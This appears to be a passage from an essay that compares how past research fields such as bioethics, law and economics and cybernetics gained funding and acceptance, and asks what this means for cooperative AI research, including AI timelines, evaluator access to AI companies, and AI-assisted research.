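Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. By the time of Muehlhauser's report, they had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines that could make almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, the field's founder, and favoured more practical work in chemistry and materials science.

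Muehlhauser thinks the two fields may have made the same mistakes. Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields, who then tried to keep them out. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, specialists in the biology of freezing changed a professional society's rules to block new members with ties to cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

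Muehlhauser also gives a simpler explanation, which is that perhaps nobody can revive a frozen person or build Drexler's machines. If so, better manners would not have helped much. Behavioural economists also annoyed other researchers, and some economists at the 1985 Chicago conference were openly hostile, yet the field did well. Bad relations with a parent discipline are therefore a weak predictor of failure unless one also knows whether the newcomers can produce results that the discipline's members can check.

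#### Bioethics

Bioethics did well partly because most American doctors did not want to spend their time on the questions that heart transplants and other new treatments raised in the 1960s. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full time. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were ready to advise them.

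In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools required one by 1984. Doctors had written no suitable textbooks, so the schools used a book by two bioethicists. Muehlhauser estimates that funders had spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics by the end of the 1970s, and says that they "got lucky" in how much their early efforts achieved.

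The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, points out that European hospitals had the same new treatments as American ones, but European medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists any major role. This comparison is better evidence than a single success because the technology was similar in both places but the outcome differed. American foundations were also spending heavily on bioethics, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gap in authority over ethics as the cause.

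Cooperative AI may have a similar gap to fill. A company that sells agents can test them thoroughly and still have no responsibility for what happens when they meet another company's agents. Multi-agent systems researchers have studied such meetings for decades, but someone still has to turn their theory into rules and tests. If governments decide they need such rules, they will probably turn to whoever has some ready. The gap would close if the large AI companies agreed on their own standards first, as European doctors did.

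### Did institutions produce the progress?

Even a complete list of fields would not explain why funded fields lasted more often. Grants and meetings may produce progress by bringing together people who would not otherwise have worked on the same problem. Promising ideas may also attract money, in which case the grants and meetings are mostly a sign that a field was going to succeed anyway.

The second explanation can account for all the figures in the invented example. Suppose 30 of the 40 fields were promising, and one promising field in five lasts whether or not it has a grant. The other ten fields never last. If funders backed 25 promising fields and five of the others, five funded fields would last. One of the five promising fields they missed would also last, which matches the table even though the grants had no effect.

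Law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules, provides evidence for both explanations. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, credits much of the field's early success to the legal scholar Henry Manne. Manne raised money to teach economics to law professors and federal judges, and to put young economists through law school. Sixteen of the 33 economists got academic posts, and by 1990 two-fifths of federal judges had attended one of his courses. So many judges are unlikely to have studied economics without organised courses.

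The field also had plenty of easy discoveries. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the University of Chicago Law School, remembered a major law review accepting articles four days after he thought of them. He said he earned tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy specialists that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Ambitious young lawyers would have noticed such opportunities without a foundation's help. Thaler had likewise applied prospect theory to consumers three years before his first grant.

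Most likely, good ideas started these fields and institutions spread them. If so, funding for a field without good results yet will mostly pay for meetings. But historians may find institutional causes because they look for them. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), Steve Heims recalls that he first wrote about what each social scientist at the Macy conferences had contributed to knowledge, and that the book "simply would not cohere". It cohered once he focused instead on elite groups and their influence over funding and publication. He may have found what really mattered, or only a better way to tell the story.

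To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which funding started or stopped for reasons unrelated to a field's promise. This happened to cybernetics in the early 1970s, when an American law stopped the armed forces from paying for research with no military purpose, which cut off funds to the Biological Computer Laboratory. Umpleby describes the law as an attempt to reduce unrest on campuses, so it was not a judgement on cybernetics. If institutions matter, the laboratory's members should have published less on the subject afterwards than similar researchers whose funding continued. Von Foerster's retirement a few years later could also have reduced their output, which makes the comparison harder.

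Law schools offer another comparison. The Olin Foundation paid for law and economics programmes at eight more universities between 1986 and 1989. One could check whether research in the field grew at each school after the money arrived or was already growing. The foundation chose leading schools, so a fair test would compare those funded early with those funded late.

The $10 million joint call of 2026 could provide a cleaner test. Reviewers rank the proposals, and those just above and just below the cut-off should be of similar quality. If the teams that narrowly miss an award later publish as much about interacting agents as the teams that narrowly win, the grants probably made little difference. With 33 awards at most, the test could detect only a large effect, but the funders could improve it by drawing lots among the proposals closest to the cut-off. Either way, they would have to keep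 the rankings and follow the unsuccessful applicants.

### Decades to acceptance

Past fields took a long time to win acceptance, and cooperative AI may not have as long. The table shows how many years passed between an early grant and a sign that an established profession or university had accepted the field. The last column applies the same interval to cooperative AI, starting from the 2021 commitment.

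| Field | Early grant | Sign of acceptance | Years | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | 1969 | Most American medical schools required a course by 1984 | 15 | 2036 |
| Behavioural economics | 1983 | Its share of economics papers rose sharply from the mid-2000s | about 22 | about 2043 |
| Cognitive science | 1960 | A university decided to create the first department in 1986 | 26 | 2047 |
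| Law and economics | 1940s | It was becoming part of mainstream legal scholarship by the 1980s | about 40 | about 2061 |
| Complexity research | 1984 | None comparable | – | – |
| Cybernetics | 1946 | None comparable | – | – |

These intervals are rough because the signs of acceptance differ in kind. Using Kahneman's 2002 Nobel prize as the sign would give behavioural economics 19 years instead of 22. The table also gives too optimistic a picture of new fields in general, since only fields that won acceptance have an interval.

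Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of explosive acceleration in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

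If Patel is right, AI will be able to match any expert nine years after cooperative AI's first large commitment. None of the fields in the table had won acceptance after nine years. At that point, cognitive science had no journal and behavioural economists had not held their first summer workshop. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031, too late to train anyone else before Patel's date. On Erdil's median, cooperative AI would have 19 years, which is longer than bioethics took to win acceptance but somewhat shorter than behavioural economics took.

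A field can be useful before it wins acceptance. In bioethics, the Belmont Report set out ethical principles for research on people only nine years after the Hastings Center opened, and its main author was a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute. If time is short, cooperative AI researchers may do more good by preparing tests and rules that governments could adopt than by trying to establish university departments.

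These dates are individual judgements, and they can change quickly. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over about three months, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. It would be unwise to plan a field around either date. Short projects that would be useful by 2030 and doctoral training that would be useful only later are both reasonable.

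### Subjects that change within months

Behavioural economists gained acceptance through the journals of an established discipline, but that route is slower for cooperative AI research if models change faster than journals review papers. If a new AI model appears every four months and review takes a year, the published paper will describe a model that is three generations old, and an economist who reads it may reasonably ask whether its findings still hold.

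Rapid change also has an advantage, because researchers can run an old test on each new model in days. In four years they could compare a dozen generations of models and learn which failures persist as models improve. Psychologists can't do the same with people, because a dozen human generations would take too long. On balance, changing models probably slow the acceptance of individual findings but could speed up the discovery of general patterns, if researchers keep their tests the same.

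### Companies that control access

When De Bondt and Thaler argued that investors overreact to news, their critics could analyse the same share prices. Outsiders rarely have equal access to AI companies' evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually deep study of one company by an outside evaluator, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Although METR could publish its main conclusions, readers can't fully check the reasoning behind them.

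Other evaluators have also had trouble getting access. Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its access during a four-month safety pilot, which could prevent a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). In September, Kelly described reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute did publish tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so any restriction was only partial. Governments can also limit access. In July, Constantin reported that the American administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

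Company control matters less for research on released models. Most of the experiments on teams of agents used models that anyone can pay to use, so other laboratories can repeat the experiments until the developer withdraws the model. For these studies, company control slows the historical pattern by adding cost and delay. It can break the pattern for unreleased models and for records of how agents treat one another while working for real customers. If only the company can examine the evidence, researchers elsewhere have to trust a result or ignore it, because they can't gradually settle the matter by repeating each other's work.

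### AI that does part of the research

None of the older fields had tools that could design an experiment, run it and write up the results. AI companies now use their models for much of this work. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without that assistance.

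The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also measures progress in building AI, not in studying how agents cooperate. But the same tools can write simulations and run thousands of trials, so they should speed up experiments in cooperative AI too.

AI will probably help most where researchers can check the answer. Patel argues that current systems are especially good at well-defined problems, which is why they have advanced so fast in mathematics. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel thinks this hardly matters for AI development, because engineers only need to know whether a new method works better. It matters more for cooperative AI, whose researchers have not yet agreed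 on how to measure success. AI may therefore produce many results on whichever measure is easiest to score, even if that measure is the wrong one.

People and institutions may also become the slowest part of the process. Suppose a study takes 12 months to carry out and another 12 to get through a journal. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls only from 24 months to just over 13. Conferences and journals could use AI to review papers too, but hiring committees would still have to decide whom to trust, and governments would still have to pass laws.

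The historical pattern is most likely to break in training and jobs. Until now, doubling a field's research took roughly twice as many researchers, or researchers who stayed twice as long. If one person can direct a hundred AI agents, a small field could produce as much as a large one, so the number of researchers would no longer be a good guide to output. The field might also have less reason to hire beginners, who have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI can now do. If it stopped training them, it could publish more every year and still have nobody to replace its founders, as happened to several programmes in cybernetics.
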